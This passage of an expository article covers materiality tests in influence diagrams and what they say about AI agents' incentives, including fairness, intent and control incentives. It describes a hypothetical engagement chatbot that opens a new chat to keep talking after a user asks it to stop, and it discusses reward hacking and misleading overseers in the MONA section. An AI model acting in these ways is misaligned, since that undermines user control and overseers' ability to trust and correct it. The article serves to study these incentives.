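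The same trick fails in a larger diagram, where two further decisions, X₂ and X₃, are supposed to carry the noisy value of C towards Y. The extra point now depends on whether X₂ matches the position that X₀ names. But X₂ and X₃ can also use Z₀ itself. If they choose their values so that X₂ XOR X₃ = Z₀, then X₀ can recover Z₀ exactly by combining them. This earns all 11 points without observing Z₀ directly, so Z₀ is immaterial in this decision problem. (The formula printed for X₂ always gives 0, which looks like a misprint. X₂ = Z₀ and X₃ = 0 would fit the stated payoffs.)

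This result rules out only one choice of probabilities and payoffs. Z₀ might still be valuable under a different choice, so the result does not prove that Z₀ is immaterial on the graph. Carey and colleagues conclude that a general proof will need new ideas to prevent other decisions from transmitting information in this way.

### Whether the Lee–Bareinboim test is complete

It is still unknown whether the Lee–Bareinboim test is complete. An observation that passes the test but is immaterial in every decision problem on its graph would show that it isn't. Carey and colleagues suggest that diagrams like the last one could lead to such a counterexample, if one exists.

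The question was open when Carey and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. In 2026, Bareinboim and colleagues described a more demanding open problem. They ask when a *single* decision problem exists in which removing any observation lowers the best score, whereas Theorem 8 may use a different decision problem for each observation.

In a related result from October 2026, *What You Earn from What You Learn* fixes a decision tree and its chance probabilities and studies the largest factor by which perfect recall could improve the best score under any nonnegative payoffs. That factor depends on which good outcomes conflict, meaning they require different actions in situations the decision-maker cannot tell apart. For example, a buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad ones cannot both buy every good car and refuse every bad one.

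The paper shows that deciding whether the gain from recall reaches a given threshold is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it harder than the NP-complete problems under a widely held assumption in complexity theory. This result does not settle the question about graphs, because the payoff in a decision tree can depend on everything that has happened, while in an influence diagram it can depend only on the variables with arrows into Y. The graphical question also allows the chance probabilities to vary.

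## What the verdicts say about an AI agent's incentives

Influence diagrams can help people make good decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training makes it maximize an objective. If an observation has no value, the system has no incentive to use it. Whether this is desirable depends on the observation.

### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable Z if changing Z, while keeping the policy fixed, would change the decision in at least one situation. If every optimal policy responds to Z, Z has a *response incentive*. Z can have a response incentive even if the agent doesn't observe it directly, because Z may influence something the agent does observe.

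Everitt and colleagues give a sound and complete test for problems with one decision. A response incentive on Z is possible if and only if a directed path from Z to the decision remains after deleting every arrow into the decision that the two single-decision checks rule out. Here the arrows must represent causes, because a response incentive is defined by what happens when something changes Z.

Carey and colleagues express the same idea in terms of materiality. They say that if Z reaches the decision only through immaterial observations, some optimal policy ignores Z. This is correct if the graph alone shows that those observations are immaterial, but it can fail if they are immaterial only in the particular problem, as with the two cameras that watch the same coin.

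### Human instructions

van Merwijk and colleagues apply their criterion to a robot that receives an order from a human before each action. They find that the orders can have positive value of information, since the robot can learn from them what the reward depends on. A one-step version has the arrows preference → order → action → outcome and preference → outcome. The order is connected to the outcome through the human's preference, which the robot cannot see.

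If the designers replace the preference with a fixed objective, such as the number of parcels moved, the arrow from preference to outcome disappears and only the chain remains. The order is immaterial whatever numbers the model uses, so some optimal policy ignores it, even if it is an order to stop. Other optimal policies may still follow the order, but the robot has no reason under this objective to prefer them.

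An agent with a response incentive may still disobey, however. Carey describes a future chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. When the user asks it to stop, it might open a new chat window to keep talking. This counts as a response because the request changed the chatbot's behavior, but it is the wrong response. For the user to stay in control, the chatbot must follow the request and must not improperly influence whether the user makes it.

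### Gender and race

Immateriality is desirable for a sensitive trait. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which high school students attend, and the school influences their education and later grades. Gender has no effect on grades in this example.

The test deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from high school. Race can therefore have a response incentive through the school, even though the program never observes race, while gender cannot. Hiding the applicant's high school from the program would remove the incentive on race, but the program would then know only the applicant's gender and could do no better than predict the same grade for everyone.

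This result connects to *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's race or gender had been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that in a single-decision problem, all optimal policies violate this requirement if and only if the trait has a response incentive. A program can still be unfair without such an incentive. For example, the grade predictor could treat men and women differently even though this would not make it more accurate.

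In another example from Carey and colleagues, a recruiter decides which candidates to put forward for jobs. If employers ignore gender, the graph is gender → recruiter's choice → hire, and gender is immaterial. If employers discriminate, the graph also has an arrow from gender to hire, and gender can be material.

The paper goes too far, however, when it infers that gender *is* material whenever it correlates with hiring given the recruiter's choice. Suppose that employers hire 80% of the men put forward and 60% of the women. A recruiter who wants as many hires as possible puts everyone forward, so gender is immaterial despite the correlation. But if putting a candidate forward costs 0.7 times the value of a hire, the recruiter profits only from putting men forward, so the employers' discrimination gives the recruiter an incentive to discriminate too. With equal numbers of men and women,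 a recruiter who knows their gender gains an average of 0.05 times the value of a hire per candidate, while one who doesn't gains nothing.

### Intent to influence something

Materiality also helps determine what an agent may be trying to influence. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a definition of intent by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends to cause an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy. This is the case if the agent prefers that policy to another, but would find the other just as good if the outcome were guaranteed.

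Suppose a recommender system shows a user either a bland or a provocative post, and later picks one of two ads. Half of the users would click only the first ad, and half only the second. A provocative post draws a reaction that reveals which ad the user would click, while a bland post draws none. The best policy is to show the provocative post and match the ad to the reaction, which gets a click every time instead of half the time. If the same reaction were guaranteed whichever post was shown, the bland post would do just as well, so the system intends to provoke the reaction.

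The post influences the click along the path post → reaction → ad → click. Carey and colleagues state that an agent intentionally manipulates a variable only if a directed path leads from its decision through that variable to the outcome. The observation through which the path enters each later decision must also be material. Here, the reaction is material for the choice of ad because it reveals the user's taste. If the system already knew that taste when choosing the ad, the reaction would be immaterial, and the system would have no reason to provoke it.

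A related concept, the *instrumental control incentive*, has the same graphical test for single decisions. The variable must lie on a directed path from the decision to the outcome. *MONA* (2025) uses this concept to analyse a way of training agents that act over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, which can teach an agent to prepare several steps ahead for a reward hack, a way of scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. MONA rewards an action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which depends partly on the action's likely consequences. The paper proves that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about where an action will lead.

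### Agents that forget and teams that cannot talk

The recommender's diagram is insoluble if the system keeps no record of which post it showed. What a reaction reveals about the user may depend on the post that caused it, so the best rule for choosing an ad depends on the rule for choosing the post.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives reasons to design AI systems that forget. Forgetting can protect sensitive data and simplify games that would otherwise be too large to solve. A distributed system also resembles a forgetful agent, because it may have to act in one place before learning what happened in another. So does a team whose members share a goal but cannot share everything they see.

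Suppose a planning program receives a human's instruction and sends a message to a second program, which operates a machine. The outcome depends on whether the machine does what the human asked. This is the coin-and-message diagram with the instruction in place of the coin. By Theorem 8, then, the instruction can be material for the planner, and the message can be material for the operator.

The tests do not cover absent-minded agents, which *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes from forgetful ones. An absent-minded agent cannot remember whether it has already made a decision, so it has to use the same rule each time. The tests assume instead that each decision has its own rule.

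### A fallback for several decisions

The incentives at one decision can depend on what happens at others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock whose code is 99, where two decisions set one digit each. The agent has an incentive to make the second digit 9 if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

Carey therefore defines four versions of an incentive, depending on which policies for the other decisions must give rise to it:

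- every policy
- every optimal policy
- at least one optimal policy
- at least one policy of any kind

Each version on this list implies the ones below it. The last version is equivalent to treating the other decisions as chance events with arbitrary probabilities. As a simple fallback, an analyst can therefore check one decision by turning all the others into chance events and applying the single-decision criterion. If the criterion rules out the incentive, none of the four versions can occur.

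The fallback is sound, but it may fail to rule out an incentive that a stronger test would rule out. Suppose one program books a room for a job candidate and another books a room for the interviewer. Both programs receive the candidate's gender, and the outcome is 1 if they pick the same room and 0 otherwise. If we treat the second program as a chance event, it might pick room A for women and room B for men. The first program would then need to use the candidate's gender to pick the same room, so the fallback cannot rule out a response incentive.

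Using gender in this way is optimal, but so is always picking room A. The Lee–Bareinboim test shows that both programs can stop observing gender without loss. The designer can therefore conclude that the best performance doesn't require treating men and women differently, which the fallback does not establish.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues also raise the concern that the other decisions may adapt when the available information changes. One alternative is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, which allows for adaptation but no longer shows which of the original decisions an incentive belongs to.

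Designers can also enforce fairness directly instead of looking for incentives. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that, at every step of a sequence of decisions, the probabilities of the agent's actions be the same as if the person's sensitive trait had been different, given the same past actions. The method constructs versions of the states and rewards that do not depend on the trait, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then use them to find a policy.

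### How far to trust a verdict

All of these tests require knowing the graph. Carey argues that experts often know what influences what, even when they don't know the exact numbers. This is especially likely for AI systems, because their designers choose the inputs and the objective. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the harder case where the causal graph is uncertain.

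Even a fully understood program can have more than one reasonable diagram. Carey's example is Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the actual reward as the outcome, the next state lies on a path from the action to the outcome, so the agent can have an incentive to control it. If we draw the estimate as the outcome, the path no longer passes through the next state and the incentive disappears, even though the program and its effects on the world are the same. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the related objection that what counts as an agent wanting something is open to negotiation.

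The verdicts also concern optimal policies, and a trained system may not follow one. It may use gender even where this is useless, or ignore an instruction that would have helped. Several papers from 2026 test behaviour directly:

- *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives language-model agents the chance to take actions such as shortcuts. To isolate the effect of usefulness, it compares cases where such an action is permitted and useful with cases where it is permitted but useless.
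- *ShutdownMod* (2026) replays recorded tasks and inserts shutdown requests at different points.
- *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) measures whether adding an incentive to an agent's software changes what the agent does. It describes the analysis of Everitt and colleagues as descriptive, because that analysis starts from an existing causal graph.

If a graphical test shows that an instruction is immaterial, an agent can reach the best possible score while ignoring it, so further training on the same objective cannot be relied on to make the agent pay attention to it.

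A verdict of "possible" means that the graph allows an incentive, not that one is likely. Carey notes that nobody has established how often such incentives are present. He suggests an argument like the one showing that d-connected variables are dependent for almost all probabilities. But an equally strong result cannot hold for materiality. In the recruiter example without costs, "put everyone forward" remains the best policy after small changes to the 80% and 60%, so gender is immaterial over a range of probabilities.

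The tests also don't show how strong an incentive is. A value of information of 0.04 and one of 0.5 both count as material, and telling them apart requires probabilities and payoffs. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker and colleagues bound the improvement without knowing the payoffs. Their factor is the largest improvement possible under any nonnegative payoffs, and they define it for any kind of extra information, including recall.

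If perfect recall can improve the score by only a small factor, forgetting can lower it only slightly, and we can know this before anyone has settled on an objective. For example, if the factor is at most 1.1, a privacy rule that makes the agent forget lowers the score it could otherwise reach by at most about 9%.

The factor for recall need not be a whole number. For example, an agent might face five equally likely situations, each with one good outcome worth 1. If the outcomes are arranged in a circle and a forgetful agent cannot secure two neighbouring outcomes, it can secure at most two of the five. An agent with perfect recall can secure all five, which gives a factor of 2.5. But if an agent already has perfect recall, the largest factor it can gain from perfect information is always a whole number.

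Deciding whether the factor reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for perfect information and harder for recall. Berker and colleagues point out that the highly effective solvers for NP problems therefore can't be applied to the value of recall.

These factors apply to decision trees and describe the payoffs most favourable to the extra information, which may be very different from a particular agent's objective, so they do not measure the strength of incentives in an influence diagram.

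Carey calls the search for a complete criterion "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety, and observes that only a handful of later works have used incentive concepts in practical experiments. He recommends starting from a safety problem and using these concepts where they help, rather than developing them first and then looking for applications. For example, if the goal is an AI system that explains its decisions, response incentives can show which observations would influence an optimal agent. But designers would also need to know how strong each influence is, and whether the system can explain its reasons at all.
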